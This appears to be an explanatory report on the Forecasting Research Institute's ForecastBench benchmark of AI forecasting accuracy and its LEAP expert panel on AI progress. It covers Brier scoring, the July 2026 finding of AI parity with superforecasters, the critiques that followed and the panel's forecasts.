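# The Forecasting Research Institute's work on AI progress: ForecastBench and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

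## What does the Forecasting Research Institute want to find out about AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is an American nonprofit that studies how people, and more recently machines, predict events, and how these predictions can help others make decisions. It runs two continuing projects on artificial intelligence. ForecastBench, which began in 2024, is a public test of how accurately language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) forecast real events. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, is a monthly survey in which experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public forecast the development of AI.

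### People and money

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) grew out of research by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania known for studying how well people predict politics. FRI announced its founding on December 13, 2022, though the charity listing in GoFundMe's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* gives the year as 2023. Tetlock is chief scientist, and Josh Rosenberg, who founded the institute with Tetlock and others, is chief executive. Ezra Karger, whom 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* introduces as research director, is also an economist in the microeconomics group at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The main papers on ForecastBench and LEAP both include a disclaimer that their views are not necessarily the bank's.

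AI was only part of the Forecasting Research Institute's original plan. Its founding announcement described Tetlock's earlier research as a proof of concept, done under conditions that gave the cleanest possible evidence about forecasting itself. Much work remained before a government or charity could use the method. The institute would study cases that ordinary forecasting handles badly, such as improbable events and outcomes decades away, and adapt forecasting to the needs of particular decision-makers. One planned project was to identify early signs of growing danger from AI. The institute's home page, *Advancing the science of forecasting*, still describes much the same program, including "novel methods for resolving unresolvable questions."

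Both AI projects depend on philanthropy, largely from Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) thank it in *ForecastBench* for money that allows FRI to maintain the benchmark until at least mid-2027. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) name it as a funder in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, along with a second donor, Craig Falls. Rosenberg (2026) wrote in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, a defense of forecasting research against a critic, that FRI had also completed research commissioned by Coefficient Giving to inform its grants.

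### Where superforecasters come from

ForecastBench and LEAP both compare other forecasters with "superforecasters," a term from Tetlock's earlier work. That work began with the finding that an attentive reader of the *New York Times* could at least compete with the experts, as Nathan Labenz, once a volunteer forecaster on Tetlock's team, summarized it in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*. Tetlock said in the same conversation that this result doesn't justify ignoring subject-matter experts.

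Around 2011 Tetlock's team entered a forecasting tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Participants estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events, and the organizers later compared the estimates with what happened. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of that tournament. Others earned the title later through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Good Judgment Inc., which runs the site, keeps the list of superforecasters, and FRI recruited LEAP's superforecasters through the company. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers co-founded the company, according to a copy of its team page on Longterm Wiki.

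Finishing in the top 2% once would prove little, since some people in any large field do very well by luck. A group that had only been lucky would slip back toward the average the next year, but Murphy and colleagues cite 2015 research by Mellers and others that found the superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of the tournament. Researchers use them as a human yardstick because their forecasting skill has been measured repeatedly, whereas a professor's or an engineer's reputation is usually based on something else.

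The measurements mostly covered geopolitics over fairly short periods. They don't establish whether forecasting skill carries over to a fast-moving technology or to events decades away. FRI had begun to test this before the institute had a name.

### The 2022 tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to studying human extinction, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, tried to improve on them. Its 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats from nuclear weapons, disease, climate change and AI, explained their reasoning, and could earn money by persuading one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023),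 the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of discussion.

### Scoring a forecast

People who disagree about 2100 can't wait to find out who is right, so for its AI projects FRI tries to write questions that resolve, meaning that the outcome becomes known at some point and FRI can score the forecasts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give an example from ForecastBench in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025): would the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu in the country before January 1, 2026? The question specifies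 the source, the number of cases and the deadline. A forecast that bird flu "could become a serious problem" specifies none of these, so the forecaster could claim to have been right almost whatever happened.

ForecastBench scores answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the baseline for a forecaster who contributes no information.

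The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening. For each of four possible answers, the table gives the score and the average the forecaster would get over many such events.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average when the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
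| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Timid and overconfident answers both worsen a forecaster's average score, whatever the true probability. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the average score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper."

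No forecaster can remove the second term, *p*(1 − *p*). It is large for events near 50:50 and small for events that are almost certain, so a person who answers easy questions will get better scores than an equally skilled person who answers hard ones. Raw Brier scores are therefore a fair comparison only when everyone has answered the same questions. A single score is also weak evidence of skill, because an 80% forecast should fail one time in five, and it takes many questions to distinguish skill from luck.

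Many LEAP questions ask for a quantity, such as the share of US work hours in 2030 that generative AI will assist. Panelists give a low, a middle and a high estimate. FRI scores these with rules that also reward honest answers, and it bases part of the panelists' pay on their scores. According to Murphy and colleagues, most earlier surveys of AI researchers paid the same whatever the answer, which leaves respondents free to express a hope or a fear instead of a considered estimate.

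Questions that resolve cleanly are hard to write. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about the use of AI during school hours because so many participants had misread it. For the question on work hours, FRI showed participants a current figure of 2% from an economics paper, but a later version of that paper put the figure anywhere from 1.6% to 6.6%. Because the starting point is so uncertain, scoring a forecast for 2030 will depend a good deal on how economists measure AI use by then.

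### What ForecastBench is for

Karger, Chen and colleagues built ForecastBench because there was no standard way to measure how accurately AI systems forecast. Earlier tests used questions whose answers people already knew, and relied on the model's training data ending before the events. For example, "Will a nuclear weapon be detonated in 2023?" is a fair test of a model trained on nothing written after 2022.

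Such tests have three weaknesses. They go out of date because each new model is trained on more recent text. A model may also have seen the answers, since developers' stated cut-off dates are often approximate and later rounds of training can add newer information. Finally, developers have a financial interest in good scores, and some ways of tuning a model to a known test are hard to detect. ForecastBench avoids leaked answers by asking only about future events, so FRI has to wait to learn the outcomes before it can score the forecasts.

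FRI has two further reasons for wanting the measurement. First, Bastani and colleagues regard forecasting as a good test of general reasoning, because it requires a system to combine gathering evidence, thinking about causes and weighing probabilities. Second, officials would need to know how accurate AI forecasts are before relying on them. Human forecasters are slow and expensive, and Rosenberg expects that AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster to obtain. An official could then ask the exact question they need answered and give the AI confidential documents to draw on.

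### What LEAP is for

Murphy and colleagues present LEAP as a response to public debate about AI, in which arguments "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts." Heads of AI companies predict systems that will cure diseases and replace whole classes of jobs, while some economists expect a modest gain in productivity. Both camps influence policy, but neither has usually made predictions that events could prove wrong. Rosenberg says one of his main reasons for entering the field was that people were making very strong claims about AI's near future, and he wanted to bring "as much rigor and reflection as possible" to them.

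The panel therefore consists largely of experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. FRI records their probabilities and reasons, plans to question them every month for at least three years, and will repeat some questions to see how views change, which a one-time survey cannot do. FRI also mixes questions that resolve within months with others that run to 2040. It hopes that accuracy on the short-run questions will help show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but this is not yet established. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) checked the first 38 XPT questions to resolve and found no clear relation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

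Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these forecasts affect decisions. Rosenberg writes that FRI has informed AI companies' policies on when to build more capable systems and has advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. Anyone can check where FRI's work is cited, for example in the International AI Safety Report. One reader of his post replied that the companies' policies are poor, and that advice based on superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made them worse. Rosenberg answered that this work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists have so far tended to agree.

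### Why one institute runs both

Both projects need a steady supply of questions with checkable answers, a scoring rule that rewards honesty, and forecasters of proven skill for comparison. FRI had assembled most of this for the XPT. The projects' staff also overlap, and Karger, Tetlock and their colleague Zachary Jacobs co-wrote both main papers.

In ForecastBench, superforecasters set the level that an AI system has to reach. In LEAP, they are a check on the experts, who know more about AI but seldom have a forecasting record and may have a professional stake in the answer. If the two groups agree, a policymaker has less reason to suspect that enthusiasm or worry has skewed the experts' forecasts. Both groups can still be wrong, though, and Rosenberg says he has been "underwhelmed" by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI capabilities, which both have often underestimated.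 FRI is now using LEAP to look for individuals who are better at forecasting AI in particular.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems' ForecastBench scores were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters' median.

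## Do language models now forecast as well as the best humans?

On yes-or-no questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench's July 2026 results and a separate contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus both suggest this. The evidence from ForecastBench is weaker than its headline result implies, mainly because FRI last collected superforecasters' forecasts in July 2024.

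### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks FRI releases a set of questions about future events, and AI developers submit a probability for each. In the original design, which Karger and colleagues describe, developers had 24 hours to answer 1,000 questions, too many for people to work through by hand. By October 2025 a round had 500 questions.

Half of these are dataset questions, which software generates from a template and a regularly updated data series, such as share prices, economic statistics or counts of conflict events. One question from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a particular 30-day period than its recent average. For each dataset question, forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The other half are market questions, which FRI takes from four prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These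 are often about one-off events, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and need only one probability each. FRI averages the scores within each type and gives the two averages equal weight.

To compare models with people, FRI recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters in 2024 and gave each person 20 questions from a shared set of 200. The public had an hour to answer, while the superforecasters had nine days and, about halfway through, could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Each question received an average of 49 forecasts from the public and eight from superforecasters, and FRI uses each group's median forecast as its answer.

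FRI has kept two main leaderboards. The baseline board ranks models without tools or extra information. The tournament board, where FRI found parity, allows search, further training and combinations of models, and its entrants also see the market price from ten days before the deadline. FRI adds a system 50 days after its first forecasts, because earlier rankings are unstable. It publishes a preliminary board for newer systems, but that board covers only dataset questions. As an example of the instability, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March, and that three of them had dropped below by mid-April.

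### Adjusting for difficulty

The superforecasters and the latest AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. FRI therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the raw scores. Suppose forecaster A scores 0.04 on a question where the average score is 0.05, and forecaster B scores 0.20 on one where the average is 0.25. B did better relative to difficulty, beating the average by 0.05 while A beat it by only 0.01, even though A's raw score is five times better.

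FRI estimates question difficulty in two ways. For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of the question's difficulty and the forecaster's skill, and estimates both together. For market questions on the tournament board, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster who submitted that price would get an adjusted score of zero, and would have to beat the market to do better.

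FRI then adds a constant, which returns the result to the familiar Brier range, and since March 2026 it has converted this to a percentage. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

The best AI systems at the time had a Brier score of 0.103. The index is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, so theirs was 67.9%. Always answering 50% earns an index of 50%, and perfect foresight earns 100%. The index depends on how close each forecast was to the outcome, not on the share of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't would lean the right way every time and score 51%.

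FRI takes the square root after averaging the Brier scores, so the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Taking the square root of each question's score before averaging would reward forecasters for rounding every probability to 0% or 100%. FRI first described the index as strictly proper, but withdrew the claim after two readers pointed out the mistake. According to Kučinskas and colleagues, the incentive to exaggerate is already very small with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds.

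Index scores are comparable only on the same date. The constant is the average difficulty of the market questions that have resolved, so it changes as more of them resolve. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous author, reconstructed the superforecasters' score on market questions in August 2026. Their adjusted score was −0.0173 and the constant was 0.0769, which gives a Brier score of 0.0596 and an index of 75.6%. In April the same forecasts had earned 80.3%. The index fell because the constant had risen by more than a third, not because the superforecasters had become less accurate.

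### From 2024 to parity

The table shows overall scores at three points before July 2026. The 2024 figures are raw Brier scores on shared questions, and the later figures are adjusted for difficulty.

| Results published | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Parity expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 | No date given |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | November 2026 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | May 2027 |

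Superforecasters clearly outperformed language models in 2024, in what remains FRI's only direct comparison of the two on the same questions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did about as well as the public's median forecast, which scored 0.121. Claude had been given the market prices, and the best model without them did worse, scoring 0.136. Giving models recent news articles did not help.

A year later, the public median had fallen from second place to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues found that the best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year, and projected that they would match the best human forecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By the following March, the projected date had moved to May 2027, partly because a straight trend line on the new scale reaches the human score at a slightly different point.

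AI systems reached parity sooner, in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish the performance of several of them from that of the superforecasters. The strongest of these was from the company Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions.

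FRI planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in fall 2026. It does not appear to have published results from that round by early December.

### How strong is the evidence?

FRI's test assumes that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate, then calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. That probability was 41% for Cassi (p = 0.41), 16% and 15% for xAI's two entries, and 14% for Google DeepMind's. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it either, since a small sample can easily hide a real difference. To show that two forecasters are equally good, FRI would need an estimate precise enough to exclude any gap large enough to matter. FRI points out that many systems' confidence intervals share much of the same range, and it sees better support for parity than for an AI lead.

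The evidence is thinnest on market questions. By August 2026, only 57 of the market questions the superforecasters had answered were resolved, compared with 521 dataset questions, yet each type makes up half of the overall score. Dominus estimates that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 Brier points on their questions (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354). Cassi beat it by 0.0220 on its own questions (0.0055 to 0.0403). These intervals overlap heavily, so Cassi's higher rank is not good evidence that it forecasts these events better than superforecasters do.

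The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, two years before the newer systems, so the comparison between them is indirect. On dataset questions, it relies on older models that answered some questions alongside the superforecasters and others alongside the newer systems, and each step adds error. On market questions, both groups are compared with the market price, which works only if the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better against the market when its price is close to 50%, so an unusual mix of questions could have favored one side. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix moved their score by only 0.0006, but that correction would not detect a change in the markets themselves. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, the newer systems face a harder test than the superforecasters did.

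Another problem, which a reader raised in a 2025 reply to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that FRI compares one AI system with the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. This put single models such as GPT-4.5 at a disadvantage. It matters less for the current leaders because they also combine forecasts. Cassi uses several models, and xAI averaged eight forecasts from one model for an earlier entry.

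### Are the systems copying the market?

Prediction markets are fairly accurate, so a system can do well by repeating their prices. GPT-4.5, the top model in October 2025, more or less did this. Its forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the July announcement, criticized FRI for not mentioning this and said that whether the leading systems do the same was "entirely unexplored." *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, had partly answered that question early in 2026. It reported that Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and has a language model reconsider when the two differ widely. A version with this step scored nearly 0.01 Brier points better than one without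 it. So Cassi's system uses the market price in its forecasts on these questions, which is different from copying it.

Dominus calculated how well a forecaster would score by only copying market prices. On August 11, 2026, always submitting the price in the prompt would have given an index of 70.9% on market questions. A system that can search the web might find a newer price, and submitting the price on the due date would have given 72.3%. The superforecasters, at 75.6%, and Cassi, at 76.6%, did better than either method of copying. But 204 of the 273 entrants on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the price in the prompt.

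The same figures suggest that Cassi's progress was real. In April, the best AI system scored 75.8%, slightly below the 76.3% that the due-date price would have scored. By August, Cassi was more than four points above the equivalent score for the due-date price.

Dominus also tested 527 forecasters individually against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi and the superforecasters were significantly better. Dominus argues that those two results can fairly be read without it because others had singled out both beforehand. The argument is more convincing for the superforecasters than for Cassi, because FRI had named Cassi for its lead on largely the same questions.

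The superforecasters could also see market prices, and some relied on them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Copying market prices is therefore a reason to doubt that scores on market questions measure the independent judgment of either people or models, but it doesn't show that the comparison between them was unfair.

### Good Judgment's other objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of language models. It also knows better than most how superforecasters work. It mainly objects that FRI compares steadily improving systems with a "frozen" human result. FRI concedes in its July post that the comparison "grows less reliable over time," and the planned new round is meant to address this.

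Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 study did not bring out the superforecasters' best work. It says they worked "largely alone," although earlier research found that teams beat individuals, and hardly updated their forecasts. "Largely alone" is an overstatement, since the second half of the nine days was a group stage. But an average of eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 on a basic Good Judgment contract, and they could not revise their answers as news came in over the following months. The AI systems don't revise theirs after the deadline either. FRI's comparison is therefore a reasonable test of one-time forecasts, but it is less informative about a professional team that follows a question for months.

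The third objection is about the questions. Developers now know the dataset templates and can prepare for them. Some market questions are much like the dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, and often need a range of outcomes instead of a yes or no. FRI plans to update its dataset questions and add questions about quantities. Neither change would produce the contest Good Judgment wants, in which decision-makers choose the topics and people keep updating their forecasts.

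Good Judgment cites outside evidence from a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently done better than the market on these decisions. It gives the example of a rate cut in September 2025, when superforecasters put the probability at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, but the gap between those forecasts is a difference of less than 0.01 in Brier score on a single question.

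### The Metaculus contest

Metaculus's FutureEval contest brings in human forecasters every season, which avoids ForecastBench's largest weakness. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, and 1.25 in spring 2026. For the spring result, Metaculus gave a 95% interval from a 4.87-point human lead to a 2.37-point bot lead.

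The people, questions and scoring rules here differ from ForecastBench's, but the result is much the same, which makes it harder to attribute parity to FRI's old human data. People do better in the individual rankings. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer contest, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, so near-parity applies only to the best AI forecasters.

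Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he has changed his mind. He argues that human judgment is often a shortcut for research that would take people too long, and that AI systems can do that research. He still describes their recent tournament successes as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions."

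### Questions with an "if"

Officials often want conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely a result is if something else happens first, such as the government adopting a policy. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI equal to or better than top humans on ordinary questions, but he reports that the models did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier. FRI staff told him in November 2026 that they expected gradual improvement and thought AI still trailed top superforecasters.

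The 2024 paper had found a related weakness in forecasting pairs of events. FRI asked models questions such as how likely both events were to happen, which requires judging how one affects the likelihood of the other. The best model scored 0.130. FRI had not asked people these questions, so it combined the superforecasters' separate forecasts as if the events were unrelated. Even this crude method did better, scoring 0.076. FRI is now preparing a new test of conditional forecasting. It is also experimenting with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see how the outcome changes.

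## What do the experts on FRI's panel expect from AI?

The median expert on LEAP expects AI to matter about as much as electricity or the automobile by 2040. That is a bigger change than the public expects, but a slower one than the heads of AI companies predicted in 2025. The experts disagree widely. FRI at first misreported one of the panel's most quoted results, a "23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030.

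### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

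FRI invited the most-cited AI researchers and those who wrote top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI and technology, people who helped build leading models or work at well-funded AI companies, and researchers at prominent policy institutes. Invitees could recommend colleagues, and FRI admitted those who met conditions such as having more than 1,000 academic citations. Most earlier surveys of AI experts approached only authors from computer science conferences, although governments also consult economists and policy specialists.

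Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 people on FRI's lists took part, so the volunteers may differ from those who declined. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which researchers on theoretical AI were more likely to respond and more worried about AI. In LEAP's first survey, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people FRI had set out to survey. Effective altruism is a movement to do good more effectively, and it includes many people working on AI risk. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents.

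FRI corrects for this with "raking," a standard method in opinion polling. It gives each respondent a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted share of people with one characteristic matches the target. It then does the same for each of the other characteristics, and repeats the cycle until all of them roughly match. If FRI adjusted only for ties to effective altruism, each respondent with such ties would count as half a person (14 ÷ 28) and each of the others as about 1.2 people (86 ÷ 72). FRI also gives each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight.

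The weighting barely changed the results, but it can only correct for characteristics that FRI recorded, such as age, education and employer. If people who expect a lot from AI are more willing to join a panel about it than otherwise similar colleagues, the weighting will not remove that bias.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, and both can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. On questions about quantities, FRI scores the low, middle and high estimates separately. The low estimate should be a number the panelist thinks the outcome has a 75% chance of exceeding, so FRI penalizes it three times as heavily for being too high as for being too low. If the low estimate is 9%, the penalty is 0.75 × 4 = 3 points for an outcome of 5%, and 0.25 × 4 = 1 point for an outcome of 13%. FRI reverses the penalties for the high estimate. Murphy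 and colleagues acknowledge that people could still exaggerate to win the large prizes for top performers.

Some questions will have no suitable data when they are due to be resolved. For these, FRI plans to ask the panelists for their best estimate of the true value and use that as the answer.

### What the panel forecast in 2025

FRI published results from the first three surveys in November 2025. The table compares the median expert with the median member of the public.

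| Question | Level when FRI asked | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours with help from generative AI, 2030 | About 4% | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% | 12% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2030 | 19% | 75% | 50% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | No figure | 25% | 15% |

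The median expert also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1%, and 12% in 2040. Even the median expert's low estimate for the share of work hours assisted by AI was 9%, more than double the current level. The middle estimate was 18%, nine times the 2% that panelists had seen as the starting figure, and so a larger increase than the table suggests.

Across 68 forecasts that bear clearly on the pace of AI, the public predicted significantly less progress than experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%. The typical gap is modest. If one expert and one member of the public were picked at random, the expert would give the faster forecast about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. Superforecasters were closer to the experts, with no significant difference in 69% of forecasts, though with only 60 superforecasters, real differences may have gone undetected. Where the two groups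 did differ, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, they thought driverless cars would provide 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030. The exception was drug discovery, where they forecast 45% for 2040 and experts forecast 25%. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public have underestimated recent progress most, and experts somewhat less.

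The panel gives little support to the common view that economists doubt AI and industry employees oversell it. Murphy and colleagues compared each profession with each of the others on every forecast and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Each profession has only around 70 to 120 members, so these tests would miss small differences, but they should have detected a wide split between economists and engineers.

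The heads of AI companies expected much more from AI than the panel did. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk of xAI agreed with a social media post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. By contrast, the median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030. That is well below the 6.8% growth implied by the recent trend, but FRI did not ask the experts how much of the shortfall they attributed to AI.

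FRI has since studied AI's effects on the US economy in more detail. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts of these effects in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which the Chicago Fed published as a working paper in March 2026. Its authors include economists from Yale, Stanford, Toronto, Virginia and Mississippi State. In the summer, LEAP's panelists forecast economic growth again, for different speeds of AI progress.

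### Uncertainty and disagreement

A median forecast doesn't show whether individual experts are unsure or are confident but disagree. To separate uncertainty from disagreement, Murphy and colleagues fit a probability curve to each expert's low, middle and high estimates and pool the curves. The variance of the pooled curve (a measure of its spread) is the average variance of the individual curves, which reflects uncertainty, plus the variance between their means, which reflects disagreement. Suppose one expert expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average individual variance is 10² = 100. The two means each lie 10 points from their midpoint, so the variance between them is also 100, and uncertainty and disagreement each account for half of the total.

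Across all the questions that allowed a range, LEAP's experts were close to this even split, with 49% of the variation coming from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37%. These shares are approximate because FRI has to guess the shape of each curve beyond the low and high estimates.

The experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which only one had been solved when FRI asked in 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. Optimists often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. Pessimists argued that AI's successes in student competitions involved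 known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. One expert called the survey's rapid scenario "unhinged," and the panel was just as divided about AI progress in general as it was about the Millennium problems.

### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

That scenario comes from LEAP's most disputed question, which was part of the first survey. FRI described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator. In the rapid one, it can write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks, and develop new cures for cancer. FRI's paper originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

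However, FRI had asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than asking for those chances. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch, and another member, titotal, explained it in detail.

A predicted share of votes can be far from a probability. For example, a forecaster might think rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The forecaster's best prediction of the vote share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. On the same assumptions, someone who predicted a 23% share would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The share and the probability are sure to match only if the forecaster expects every panelist to choose "rapid" if rapid progress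 happens and none to choose it otherwise.

Few panelists are likely to have done this calculation during a long survey. titotal suspects that many gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions, and no later correction can separate them.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario is ambitious. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below one in 1,000. Anyone who expected less progress still had to choose "slow," the lowest option, and presenting so much progress as the minimum may have pulled answers upward. The objection is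 stronger for robots than for software, where AI had improved a great deal by 2026.

FRI accepted the criticism of its wording. The corrected paper reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, though copies with the old wording are still online. FRI defended the question's design on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives FRI a number to score forecasts against. Karger added that predicting the vote separates a panelist's own view from the group's. For example, even if Bob will call progress "rapid" whatever happens, his prediction of what his colleagues will say is still useful.

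titotal replied that a single number cannot separate the two. A panelist who predicts 50% may be unsure about AI, or may think that the panel will choose at random. A better survey would ask directly for the probability of each scenario and add a second question that FRI could score.

Karger also argued that the mistake does not greatly affect the paper's five main findings, each of which is supported by several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that it does not invalidate the rest of the results. The mistake does weaken the comparison with the heads of AI companies, for which the 23% was the most direct evidence. But the jobs forecast and the panel's later forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) support the same conclusion.

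### Higher expectations in 2026

In April and May 2026, FRI repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 that it had asked in the first survey. Panelists place AI on the "technological Richter scale," which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10.

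According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. These figures compare the same people at both dates, so the rise isn't due to new panel members. Still, 74% of people stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

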